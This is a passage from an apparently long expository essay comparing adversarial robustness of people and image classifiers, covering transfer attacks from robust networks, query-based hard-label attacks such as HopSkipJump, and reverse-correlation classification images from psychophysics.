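Gaziv and colleagues trained a second network with the same design and training method as the one used to compute the attack, but from a different random start, and showed it the same images as the participants. This made the comparison with people fairer, because the attack was computed using the first network's exact gradient, which was only a stand-in for the gradient of the second network or of a person. Disrupting people as much as the second network took a perturbation about twice as large.

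The earlier approximation helps to interpret this. Write $g_t$ for the twin's gradient, and $\theta_t$ and $\theta_p$ for the angles that the twin's and the person's gradients make with the guide's. If the same push is enough to change either one's answer, the ratio of the budgets they need is

$$\frac{\epsilon_{\text{person}}^{\text{transfer}}}{\epsilon_{\text{twin}}^{\text{transfer}}}\approx\frac{\|g_t\|\cos\theta_t}{\|g_p\|\cos\theta_p}\approx 2 .$$

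The twin shares the guide's design, training images and training method, so its gradient is probably much better aligned with the guide's than any person's is. If people's gradients were as well aligned as the twin's, people would be twice as robust as the network. If the twin's were twice as well aligned as people's, the mismatch would explain the whole factor of two, and people would be just as fragile as the network. If the gap in alignment were even larger, people would be more fragile than the network.

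The approximation is crude at a budget of 30, but it fairly clearly overstates people's advantage over this robust network. That advantage is at most roughly a factor of two and could easily be smaller. This fits the moderate version of the access explanation, which holds that people are about as fragile as a robust network. It gives little support to the strong version, because the ordinary network's twin was highly sensitive to perturbations that people barely registered.

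### Did the attack fool people or change the picture?

Elsayed and colleagues could call their participants' answers mistakes because people with unlimited time still generally saw the original object. They expected this to be harder to justify if an image fooled people without a time limit. We normally decide what a picture shows by asking people, so if people who look carefully at a perturbed image of a dog say "cat", it is hard to show that they are wrong.

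Gaziv and colleagues use a budget of 30, and 2020 work by Tramèr and others suggests that even 20 leaves room to paste in a picture of the target. A rough calculation shows how much room. Gaziv and colleagues put the typical L2 distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. If the differences are spread evenly, replacing a fraction $s$ of one photograph with part of another costs

$$130\sqrt{s},$$

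so a budget of 30 pays for $s=(30/130)^2\approx 5\%$ of the image. That is a square about 52 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. A budget of 20 pays for a square about 34 pixels wide. Either is large enough for a small but recognizable animal.

Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending each starting photograph with a randomly chosen photograph of the target category, as far as the budget allowed. People's answers stayed at the baseline for every budget up to 30. By the same arithmetic, such a blend is at most about 23% target, so people saw a faint image of one animal over a clear picture of another. The failure shows that using the guide changes people's answers far more effectively than blending does within the same budget. The researchers did not try pasting in a small animal. Pasting seems unlikely to match the 60% reached with the guide, since the original animal would still fill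 most of the picture, but this is a guess.

Running the attack in reverse gives a better clue to what the guide is doing. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a robust ResNet-50 to push images towards their *correct* labels. Sixty-two people each sorted 288 images into 16 kinds of animal after seeing each image for 17 milliseconds. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original images to 84% with an L2 budget of 20. Three standard ways of improving contrast and lighting made no significant difference, even though they changed the images more.

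Damaging an image cannot make it easier to recognize, so the network's gradient must point to features that people use. Talbot and colleagues found that the perturbations also helped people learn. In one task, novices learned to tell four kinds of moth apart, and some started with images whose enhancement was gradually removed. On a final test with unmodified photographs, novices who got both this enhancement and easier images at the start scored 60%, compared with 47% for a control group and 25% for guessing. Those who got the enhancement without the easier images scored 58%.

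The enhanced images of one kind of moth had larger spots on the wings. In a picture of an antelope, the network had blurred or nearly erased some buffalo standing behind it. These are small edits to what the picture shows. If the attacks of Gaziv and colleagues work the same way in the opposite direction, many of the people who answered "cat" were probably describing the edited picture correctly.

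There are similar doubts about budgets that network researchers treat as harmless. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) defends a network that combines predictions from many of its own layers and from several resolutions of the image. Other researchers had reported breaking it, but a programming error had let their perturbations reach up to 20 times the intended L∞ budget of 8/255. Fort then attacked the network within that budget and showed two of the successful images to a lecture audience, with a short list of labels. The audience mostly chose the same wrong labels as the network, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea.

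Fort concludes that some successful attacks change the features that both people and networks use, so researchers should not automatically count them as failures of the network. The evidence about people is thin because it comes from only two images, both already known to have fooled the network, and Fort reports no vote on the clean versions. He measured the network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. If the two images came from there, they may have been hard to make out even before the attack.

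How the attack works matters more to the dispute between access and representation than what these images are called. The attack by Gaziv and colleagues worked on people whose answers had not been used to design it, and it seems to work by changing visible features. It lowers the perturbation budget known to change people's answers, as the access explanation predicts, but it also behaves much as the representation explanation says a successful attack must.

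### Why an L2 budget of 30 does not refute the crocodile conjecture

An L2 budget of 30 is nearly eight times the 3.9 that the crocodile conjecture's L∞ limit of 0.01 permits.

One might hope to fit an L2 change of 30 inside the limit by spreading it thinly. But the thinnest possible spread is an equal change to all 150,528 numbers, which still requires

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\;\ge\;\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}=\frac{30}{388}\approx 0.077$$

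for each number, or about 20 brightness levels. The conjecture allows 2. Any less even spread needs a larger change somewhere. So every perturbation that uses the whole budget of 30 breaks the conjecture's limit, whatever it looks like.

Gaziv and colleagues estimate that their best guide needed an L2 budget of 9 before people chose the target category more than 10% of the time. That budget is still more than twice what the conjecture permits. The table compares the main human tests on a common scale. For the two tests that set an L2 budget, it lists the minimum number of levels that this calculation gives.

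| | Viewing time | Largest change to one number, in levels of 255 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 ms, then masks | 32 | More errors than with flipped perturbations |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | Unlimited | 2 | Intended image of a pair chosen 52% of the time |
| Gaziv and colleagues, L2 of 30 | 200 ms | At least 20 | Target category named about 60% of the time |
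| Talbot and colleagues, L2 of 20 | 17 ms | At least 13 | Accuracy up from 75% to 84% |
| What would refute the conjecture | At least 100–200 ms | 2 | Bananas usually called a crocodile |

None of the attacks meets every condition of the conjecture. Only the 2-level test of Veerabadran and colleagues falls within the conjecture's budget, and its participants compared two images instead of naming one. But none of the attacks was a strong attempt to refute the conjecture, because Veerabadran and colleagues used guide networks without adversarial training for their small perturbations, and Gaziv and colleagues report their large effects at large budgets.

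### Weaknesses that a stand-in cannot reveal

If a surrogate responds to a pattern that people ignore, the attacker wastes some of his budget on it, and the attack on the person may fail. When the surrogate ignores a pattern that people respond to, its gradient in that direction is zero, so the search never moves in that direction. People could therefore have a severe weakness that none of these experiments would detect.

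Networks certainly ignore things that matter to people. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual attack and looks for the changes that are *large* but leave the network's answer alone. The condition for a successful image $x'$ is

$$\|x'-x\|_2>\epsilon_l \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')=y ,$$

with $\epsilon_l$ now a minimum size. On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, objects dissolved into coloured noise while the network went on giving the correct label with almost complete confidence. At an L2 distance of 16, a separately trained network recognized only 48.5% of them. A pilot with five people also found a gap between people and the attacked network, though five is too few to say how large it is. Adversarial training did not make these images harder to produce. Robust networks therefore also have directions in which an image can change enormously without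 affecting their answer.

Attacking many networks at once narrows the search further, because it favours perturbations that affect all of them and discards those that affect only one. This helps if people resemble the average network. But the ten networks that Elsayed and colleagues used were all feedforward, so the ensemble would miss any weakness that comes from feedback. Gaziv and colleagues likewise relied on versions of a single design. They describe their results as lower bounds on human sensitivity and leave open which weaknesses everyone shares and which vary between individuals.

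To find an individual's weaknesses, an attacker would have to fit the surrogate to that individual. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, carried out one round of this with handwritten digits. They steered a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic images step by step, towards digits that one classifier labelled, say, a 3 and another labelled a 7. The 246 participants whose data they kept gave 116,715 answers to nearly 20,000 such images. Training classifiers on these pooled answers made them about 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting what people would say. Further training on one participant's answers added about another 5 points for that participant.

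Eighteen people then completed 500 trials each in the laboratory. Wei and colleagues fitted a network to each person, paired the participants, and generated new digits that one member of each pair should read one way and the other member another way. The two people split between the intended readings only about 3 points more often than with the first set of digits. When they did split, each person gave the reading meant for them about 12 points more often than before. A network fitted to a few hundred of a person's answers therefore captured a little of what was particular to that person's perception.

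These digits don't count as adversarial examples, because Wei and colleagues made them ambiguous on purpose and there was no original image for a perturbation to stay close to. Neither do the faces in a follow-up, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), in which 66 people judged the emotions in 1,678 generated images with uncertain expressions. People are easiest to sway, and to tell apart, when an image is already on the border between two answers. When the image is a clear photograph with only a small perturbation, nearly everyone gives the same answer nearly every time, so the attacker learns much less from each trial about the person he is trying to fool.

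## How many questions an attack needs and how many a person can answer

An attacker can also question the person directly instead of using a stand-in. Hard-label attacks do this to networks, using only the label the network gives each image. On standard photographs, they need thousands of answers to produce any wrong label and tens of thousands to produce a chosen one, whereas a person who answers every three seconds gives 1,200 an hour. Much of this gap comes from the number of ways a photograph can change. An attacker who knew which changes matter to people could close most of the gap, but nobody has shown how to identify them.

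### Walking along the boundary

Each image can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for every number in the image. The decision boundary for "crocodile" separates the images that the target classifies as a crocodile from all the others. An attacker who wants the target to classify a photograph of bananas as a crocodile looks for the point on the crocodile side of the boundary that is closest to the photograph.

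The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced, starts from an ordinary photograph of a crocodile and works its way towards the bananas:

1. Take a small random step sideways, which leaves the distance to the banana photograph unchanged.
2. If the target still answers "crocodile", take a small step towards the bananas.
3. If it still answers "crocodile", keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the last one that worked.
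4. Adjust the two step sizes and repeat until the steps towards the bananas shrink to nothing.

The attacker adjusts the size of the sideways step so that about half of these steps stay on the crocodile side, which suggests that the boundary is roughly flat at that scale. In one example, Brendel and colleagues started with an image of a dalmatian and moved it towards an image of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 answers from the network, no trace of the dalmatian was visible, but the network still labelled the image a dalmatian.

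Without gradients, the attack took 1.2 million queries per image on a ResNet-50 to reach the point where it stopped improving. DeepFool, which uses gradients, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Both found perturbations of almost the same size, with a median L2 norm of a little over 0.1, so the lack of gradients mainly increased the number of queries. At three seconds an answer, a person would need 1,000 hours to answer 1.2 million questions, though far fewer are enough if the attacker only wants a change that is hard to see.

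### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every step that fails, even though a failure also carries information about where the boundary is. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures too. Each round of their attack has three parts:

1. *Find the boundary by bisection.* Blend the current image with the original, half and half, and ask for a label. The answer shows which half of the line between them contains the boundary. Halve that part again, and so on. With 150,528 numbers, the recommended precision takes about 26 halvings.
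2. *Estimate the gradient.* From the boundary point, try many tiny random changes, called probes, and note which ones get the wrong label the attacker wants. Add up those probes and subtract the rest. The sum points roughly in the direction in which the evidence for the wrong label rises fastest.
3. *Step.* Move in that direction, halving the step until the target gives the wrong label, and start the next round.

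The first round uses 100 probes and round $t$ uses $100\sqrt t$, so 20,000 answers are enough for about forty rounds. Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median L2 size of the perturbation after a given number of answers and the time a person would need to give them.

| Answers | Time for a person, at 3 seconds each | Any wrong label: Boundary Attack | Any wrong label: HopSkipJump | Chosen label: Boundary Attack | Chosen label: HopSkipJump |
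|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 minutes | 36.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 4 hours | 32.0 | 2.3 | 82.9 | 38.8 |
| 20,000 | 17 hours | 2.7 | 0.8 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

A person would need seventeen hours to give 20,000 answers. Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so an attacker could get that many from it in eleven minutes.

Chen and colleagues also ran a version of their attack that keeps the L∞ norm small. With 20,000 answers, its median perturbation for a chosen label was 0.091, about nine times the crocodile conjecture's limit of 0.01, although they cite a gradient attack that reached about that limit on ImageNet. So an ordinary ResNet-50, which is known to be fragile, would usually pass the crocodile test if the attacker had only this method and 20,000 answers. Nobody has put even that many well-aimed questions to one person about one photograph,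 so people's resistance so far is weak evidence that they are any more robust than the model.

Some of the procedure would have to change for people. A blend of bananas and a crocodile looks like a double exposure, and a person free to answer "both" or "neither" would give the attacker no boundary to follow. Chen and colleagues point out that adding an "unknown" label might protect a network in the same way. Making the person choose one of the two labels avoids this problem.

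The probes are also far too small for an ordinary display to show. Their recommended length is the current distance from the original divided by the number of dimensions. At a distance of 40, that is less than 0.0003 in L2, whereas changing a single number in the image by one brightness level moves it 0.0039. Larger probes may work just as well. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) lengthened them by several orders of magnitude on small images without making HopSkipJump noticeably worse.

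### What the answer to a random probe is worth

The number of probes needed for a good gradient estimate follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the boundary is flat near the current image and that the target always gives the same answer to the same image. Let $g$ be the true gradient direction, scaled to length 1. Draw $B$ random probes $u_1,\dots,u_B$, each with $d$ coordinates from a standard normal distribution (only their directions matter here), and let $y_b$ be $+1$ if probe $b$ gets the wrong label and $-1$ if it doesn't. The estimate is

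$$v=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}y_b\,u_b .$$

On a flat boundary, $y_b$ is just the sign of $g\cdot u_b$. Multiplying the probe by its answer therefore makes its component along $g$ positive every time, and the average of these components is the mean absolute value of a standard normal number, $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$. In every other direction the answer has nothing to do with the sign of the probe, so the components tend to cancel. What remains in each such direction has a variance of $1/B$, and with $d-1$ of them the leftover squared length is about $d/B$. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then given by

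$$\cos^2\theta\;\approx\;\frac{2/\pi}{2/\pi+d/B},\qquad\text{or}\qquad B\;\approx\;\frac{\pi}{2}\,d\,\frac{\cos^2\theta}{1-\cos^2\theta}.$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive a more general version that allows for inconsistent answers, which raise the number of questions needed. Vision researchers use much the same average to make a classification image, a map of how each pixel influences an observer's answer.

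Take a cosine of 0.5, which would let the attacker manage with twice the ideal perturbation budget. For a standard colour image,

$$B\approx\frac{\pi}{2}\times 150{,}528\times\frac{0.25}{0.75}\approx 79{,}000 ,$$

or 66 hours at three seconds a trial. Three seconds is also optimistic, since it is the fast end of the range in the experiments of Elsayed and colleagues.

An attacker who wanted this accuracy throughout would have to send a full set of probes at every step. HopSkipJump uses rougher estimates. Its first 100 probes give a cosine of only about 0.02, but the errors in different rounds are independent and partly cancel. If the gradient hardly changes along the way, forty rough estimates from 500 probes each add up to the same direction as one estimate from 20,000. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw something like this on small images. With up to five times as many probes per round, each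 round achieved more, but the progress for a given total number of answers stayed about the same.

The total number of answers therefore matters most. On a flat boundary, 20,000 answers give a cosine of 0.28, enough for an attack with about 3.6 times the ideal budget. Real boundaries curve, so some early answers become outdated as the image changes.

### How many answers people have given

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write that hard-label attacks can work on anything an attacker can query often enough, "in principle, even humans". The trial counts of existing experiments give an idea of how many queries that might take.

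A session in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments had 130 trials. Ten were warm-ups, ten showed a plain shape to measure lapses, ten showed unperturbed photographs, and the other 100 showed the images of interest. An attacker would need similar checks and so couldn't use every trial as a probe.

Guo and colleagues got many more answers from the participants in their image-comparison test. Fifty people worked online in sessions of 100 trials and could do as many sessions as they liked. The median participant did 1,638 trials, and together they did about 138,000. They stayed attentive, answering correctly on 97.4% of the occasional trials that showed two obviously different images. At three seconds a trial, 1,638 answers take 82 minutes. If all those answers were about a single image, they would give a cosine of 0.08, enough for an attack with about twelve times the ideal budget, which is poor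 but still far better than random noise.

A crowd could answer the questions faster than one person, because the probes within a round don't depend on one another's answers and can be divided among many people. Only the bisection and the steps have to happen in sequence. Split among fifty people, the 79,000 trials in the example come to about 1,600 each, slightly fewer than the median participant completed in the study by Guo and colleagues. An ordinary online experiment could therefore produce one accurate estimate at full resolution, at least if people answer consistently. But pooled answers reveal only the sensitivities that the participants share. If each person has different weaknesses, pooling averages them out, and the attacker would still need 66 hours with one observer.

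### Searching fewer dimensions

The number of probes grows in proportion to $d$, but the attacker doesn't have to search all 150,528 dimensions. He can choose a limited set of patterns in advance and add only mixtures of them to the image, which restricts the search to a subspace. For example, he could divide the image into a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each seven pixels wide, and make every square slightly lighter or darker. That leaves 1,024 dimensions, 147 times fewer, so reaching a cosine of 0.5 within this subspace takes about 540 trials, or 27 minutes instead of 66 hours.

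The table shows what an attack could achieve in each case with the number of trials used in actual experiments. The participants were doing other tasks, so these results are calculated and assume consistent answers.

| Answers | Who gave that many | Cosine, whole image | Cosine within 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One session of Gaziv and colleagues, without checks | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 950 | The busiest participants of Elsayed and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.61 |
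| 1,638 | The median participant of Guo and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| About 138,000 | All fifty participants of Guo and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.99 |

However, the last column measures only how well the attacker knows the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace. Let $\rho$ be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies there, and $k$ the number of dimensions searched. The cosine with the full gradient is then

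$$\cos\theta\approx\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{2/\pi}{2/\pi+k/B}} .$$

Reducing the number of dimensions doesn't help by itself. A random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional image space contains about $k/d$ of the gradient's squared length, which is 0.7% for 1,024 dimensions. After 540 trials, the attacker's estimate would have a cosine of about 0.04 with the full gradient, slightly worse than if the attacker had spent the same trials on the whole image.

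If the subspace contains a quarter of the squared length, the same 27 minutes give a cosine of 0.25. Reaching that cosine by searching the whole image would take about 15,800 trials, or 13 hours. For someone who gives 1,638 answers, searching a set of 1,024 patterns works better than searching the whole image as long as the set contains more than 1.4% of the squared length, which is only twice the share of a random set.

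Results on neural networks support the idea that the number of queries an attack needs depends largely on the input's dimension. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of queries from 5,000 to 20,000, the perturbations HopSkipJump needed to produce a chosen label shrank by about an eighth on handwritten digits with 784 numbers each, by about half on CIFAR-10 pictures with 3,072, and by almost three quarters on ImageNet. On the small images, the attack had already made most of its progress within the first 5,000 queries. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the required number of queries depends on the input dimension and on how smooth the boundary is. The networks and tasks also differed, so dimension may not be the whole explanation.

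Attackers of networks already use prior knowledge to decide where to search. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier variant of the Boundary Attack that greatly reduced the number of queries by combining coarse, low-frequency noise with the gradient of a surrogate model. More recent attacks often use "ray search", which looks for the direction in which the smallest perturbation changes the label. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two directions at the same distance from the original. If only one changes the label, that direction is better, and the attack doesn't need to locate either boundary exactly.

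*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogate models to guide this kind of search. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents a faster ray search and a version that also uses prior knowledge, and reports that the two together outperform 13 earlier attacks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) considers budgets of fewer than 100 queries, which is fewer than a person can answer in one session. It argues that the usual starting directions ignore what is known about a model's vulnerabilities and are hard to refine with so few answers.

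For people, the best hints so far come from robust networks. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 30 leave human object recognition intact, yet perturbations of that size guided by a robust network changed most answers. The gradient of a single guide network spans a one-dimensional subspace, which evidently captures far more of what sways people than a random direction would. An attacker could build a larger subspace from the gradients of several guides, perhaps adding some coarse patterns, and use a person's answers to find the best mixture. Nobody seems to have measured $\rho$ for such a subspace, although whether 27 minutes of questions would help an attacker depends on it.

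Much of the barrier comes from the image's high dimension, and an attacker can avoid this only for weaknesses he can roughly anticipate. If people's weaknesses lie along coarse patterns or the features that robust networks use, a few hundred consistent answers might be enough to tailor an attack to one person. But a fine pattern peculiar to one person would lie mostly outside any obvious subspace, and searching for it would still take the full 66 hours for a single accurate estimate.

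## Estimating what sways an observer from answers to noisy images

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied perception by adding random noise to a picture or sound, asking a person what it was, and working out which parts of the noise pushed the answer one way or the other. This method is called reverse correlation, and the map of weights it produces is called a classification image. For simple tasks, an outsider can therefore estimate something very like a person's gradient. But the estimate is an average over noisy images, and the tasks have mostly involved faint patterns and blurred faces, which people often misjudge anyway.

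### Tones, then lines

Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, traces the method to a graduate student (evidently himself) who needed a thesis topic in 1965. The student taped the noise in which listeners were trying to detect a faint tone, hoping to find out what in the sound made them report one. At first the tone was too faint to find in the recordings. By 1971, Ahumada and a colleague were generating the sounds on a computer and relating listeners' ratings to the energy at each frequency. At some frequencies, extra energy made listeners less inclined to report a tone. The weights on the frequencies also differed between trials with a tone and trials without one, which a single fixed set of weights can't explain.

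The first visual maps, published in 1996, came from a vernier task, in which an observer judges whether two lines are aligned. The left line never moved, and the right one was either level with it or one pixel higher. An ideal observer would ignore the left line, which carries no information. After 1,600 trials, one observer's map showed weights around both lines. Ahumada attributes this to the observer being unsure of the exact position on the screen and so having to compare the two. This gives an attacker a small weakness to exploit, because noise around the left line sways the answer but has no bearing on the correct one.

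*Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* describes the basic calculation, in which the experimenter averages all the noise that led to one answer and subtracts the average of the noise that led to the other.

### Why the subtraction works

Suppose an observer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and gives answer 1 if the total exceeds some criterion and answer 0 if it doesn't. Write $w$ for the list of weights, scaled to length 1, and $n$ for the noise, with an independent normal value of standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. The noise splits into a part along $w$ and a part at right angles to it:

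$$n=(w\cdot n)\,w+n_\perp .$$

Only the first part affects the total. Because the noise is Gaussian, the two parts are independent, so the answer carries no information about $n_\perp$, which still averages zero among the trials with either answer. What survives the averaging must therefore lie along $w$. Ahumada works out its size. If the observer gives answer 1 on a fraction $p$ of trials with a given stimulus, then

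$$E[n\mid 1]-E[n\mid 0]=\frac{\alpha\,\sigma\,\varphi(Z(p))}{p(1-p)}\;w ,$$

where $\varphi(Z(p))$ is the height of the standard normal curve at the point that cuts off a fraction $p$, and $\alpha^2$ is the share of the variability in the observer's decisions that comes from the added noise. The rest comes from internal noise.

Internal noise appears only in $\alpha$, so it makes the map fainter without changing its direction. If a person answers inconsistently for reasons unrelated to the image, the experimenter only needs more trials.

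A rare answer is individually more informative than a common one. If 25% of answers are wrong, the noise on an average error trial lies three times as far along $w$ as the noise on an average correct trial. Ahumada noticed in the earliest images that the errors gave clearer pictures. But a task with few errors is still inefficient, because by the formula a trial in a task with 1% errors contributes about a ninth as much to the map as a trial in a task where the answers split evenly. Lapses make this worse, since they alone can produce a 1% error rate. So experimenters increase the noise or weaken the signal until people often make errors.

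### What the average leaves out

People are not linear observers, and their gradients change from image to image. The subtraction still means something definite. Let $p(x)$ now be the probability that a person gives answer 1 to image $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the average of $p(x+n)$ over the noise. For Gaussian noise,

$$E[n\mid 1]-E[n\mid 0]=\frac{\sigma^2\,\nabla q(x)}{q(x)\,(1-q(x))},\qquad \nabla q(x)=E\big[\nabla p(x+n)\big].$$

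The map is proportional to the person's gradient, averaged over all the noisy versions of the image. This follows from an identity that can be proved by integration by parts. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* applies the identity to the firing of neurons, and *Features and dimensions* also relies on it. If $p$ is nearly linear over the range of the noise, the average is close to the gradient at $x$, which is what an attacker wants.

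The average can also cancel out. Some cells in the visual system respond to a striped pattern whether the stripes are light on dark or dark on light. In pure noise, adding the pattern raises such a cell's response on half the trials and lowers it on the other half. In simulations by Dehghani (2026), reported in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, averaging recovered the pattern that drives an ordinary unit almost perfectly (0.990, where 1 is a perfect match) but missed the pattern that drives a unit responding to both versions (0.061). Analyzing which pixels vary together before a response recovered it (0.989).

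This failure is less serious for an attacker who starts from a photograph. Suppose the response to image $x$ is $(f\cdot x)^2$, where $f$ is the striped pattern. Its gradient is $2(f\cdot x)f$, and averaging the gradient over noise centred on $x$ gives the same value, which is zero only if the photograph contains none of the pattern. If the photograph already has light stripes on a dark ground, they fix the sign, and ordinary averaging finds the right direction.

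Fine-grained weaknesses are harder to find. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a full-size photograph about 39 in L2, ten times the largest change the crocodile conjecture allows. The map therefore describes how people respond on average to noisy versions of the photograph, and it could miss a weakness that exists only close to the clean one.

The noise also has to be Gaussian for the identity to hold. An experimenter can use coarser, correlated noise and correct for the correlations by multiplying the estimate by the inverse of the noise covariance. But *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* shows that this correction gives a distorted estimate when the stimuli are patches of real photographs and the response is nonlinear. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* likewise claims an unbiased estimate only for a linear observer.

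People are not perfectly linear observers, even in the vernier task. In *Nonlinear features in vernier acuity*, Barth, Beard and Ahumada could reject the best linear model after fitting it to each observer separately. The first nonlinearity they considered was uncertainty about position. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* avoids assuming a linear template and computes both an average map and a map of pairwise effects. However, Murray, Bennett and Sekuler, in *Classification images predict absolute efficiency*, proved that the map of a noisy linear observer determines how efficiently that observer uses the image, and proposed checking this prediction against people's performance. Judging by the title, the predictions were accurate. A linear model can be wrong in detail and still predict most of what a person does in a simple task,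 which is probably good enough for a crude attack.

### Letters and faces that were not there

Reverse correlation can work even when the noise covers no image. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns showed people pure white noise and had them look for the letter S, or for a smile on a face. The observers firmly believed they saw them. Reverse correlation on their answers produced pictures of the S and the smile they had been looking for.

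In a later experiment, described in Discover magazine, researchers told five people that half of the random black-and-white grids they saw hid a face, though none did. Each person judged over 10,000 grids at about a second apiece, which took nearly three hours. With black-and-white squares instead of Gaussian noise, the subtraction is even simpler to interpret. Its value at each square is proportional to the average effect of switching that square from black to white.

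These experiments are striking evidence that a person's answers can reveal a pattern the experimenter never displayed. But the noisy images they used are very different from a clear photograph. The random speckles had no other image content to outweigh, so they could decide the answer, and saying "yes" to a grid of noise is a much smaller mistake than saying "crocodile" to a picture of bananas.

According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, experiments with pure noise also typically took thousands of trials per person, and later ones cut this to several hundred by adding the noise to a blurred face. One likely reason is that the base face fixes where the eyes and mouth are. In pure noise, someone may imagine the face a little higher on one trial and lower on the next, which blurs the average. In the later experiments, the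 participant typically compares two noisy versions of the same face and picks, for example, the more trustworthy one. The resulting maps are blurry even if the base face is sharp.

Bubbles, another technique from Gosselin and Schyns, covers the image with a mask instead of adding noise to it. The mask has a few randomly placed soft-edged holes, and the experimenter finds out which hole positions tend to go with correct answers. If people can name an expression only when a hole falls on the eyes, they must be using the eyes. An attacker can learn from this which regions to concentrate on, but not whether to make a pixel there lighter or darker, so he would still have to estimate a gradient within those regions.

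Statistical improvements have reduced the number of trials needed. Murray's review, *Classification images* (2011), covers fifteen years of them, including tests for whether a map differs from chance and the use of prior assumptions to reduce the number of unknowns. For example, assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar weights leaves an experimenter fewer values to estimate, much as searching a coarse grid does for an attacker. Both methods miss fine detail if the weights actually vary sharply between neighbouring pixels.

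### Letting the answers steer

In classical reverse correlation, the experimenter chooses the noise in advance, so most trials show images far from anything interesting. In 2008, Sanborn and Griffiths introduced an alternative called Markov chain Monte Carlo with people. It adapts a standard algorithm that draws samples from a complicated distribution by taking random steps and accepting some of them. The participant sees the current image beside a randomly altered version and picks the one that looks more like a cat, for example. The chosen image becomes the current one, and the process repeats.

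Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, explain why this works without assuming that people calculate probabilities. Let $\ell(x)$ be how well image $x$ fits the request. If the person picks the better fit, subject to random noise of a suitable form, then

$$P(\text{choose new})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\,(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}})}} ,$$

where a larger $\gamma$ means more consistent choices. In the long run, the chain visits each image in proportion to $e^{\gamma\ell(x)}$ and so spends most of its time among images that fit well. A noisy answer is part of the machinery here, since occasional "wrong" choices let the chain escape from dead ends. The proof does need the noise to be independent from one trial to the next.

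A choice between two images conveys at most one bit, so Harrison and colleagues replaced it with a slider. In each trial, the participant uses the slider to adjust one feature of the stimulus, such as the lightness of a colour, until the stimulus best fits the request. The next trial keeps that setting and varies another feature. Averaging several people's settings at each step reduces the noise and makes the procedure less like sampling and more like optimization.

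Harrison and colleagues compared the two methods on colours for words such as "lavender" and "eggshell". New participants rated the colours found with sliders as better matches, and the advantage remained after the researchers accounted for slider trials taking longer. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) ran the slider method on the language model GPT-4 by asking it to fill in a missing number in a colour code. This works because the method needs only answers from its subject.

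Two other experiments by Harrison and colleagues come closer to an attack. In one, 110 people each adjusted seven features of recorded neutral sentences, including pitch and speed, to make the speaker sound angry, happy or sad. Every chain started from the unaltered recording, and the same person completed all 21 steps. The other experiment used faces from StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic portraits. Harrison and colleagues reduced its many controls to the ten main ways in which its faces vary, and asked people to make the face look "serious" or "youthful", for instance. They averaged five answers per step. In both experiments, other people rated the results highly after only one pass through the features.

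| Task | What varied | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two lines, Ahumada | Noise at every pixel | 1,600 from one person |
| Hidden face, *Discover* | Random black and white squares | Over 10,000 per person |
| Blurred base face | Noise over the face | Several hundred per person |
| Emotional voice, Harrison and colleagues | Seven features | 7 per pass, from one person |
| Generated face, Harrison and colleagues | Ten features | 50 per pass, from many people |

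The searches in the last two rows needed far fewer responses than the thousands of queries that hard-label attacks need. A slider setting gives more information than a button press, but the main reason is that these searches vary only seven or ten features, each of which makes an obvious difference. Such a search can't find a fine pattern of pixels, because no slider produces one. It also doesn't stay near an original image, so the portrait at the end of a chain may show a different person. Participants also aren't making a mistake when they call an angry-sounding recording angry.

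### From a map to an attack

To test a classification image as an attack, one would scale it down to a small budget, add it to a clean image and count how often observers changed their answer. Ahumada instead interpreted his vernier map as evidence about how people compare lines, and Harrison and colleagues checked their results with ratings. It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on a photograph, but Ahumada's theory predicts the result for a linear observer.

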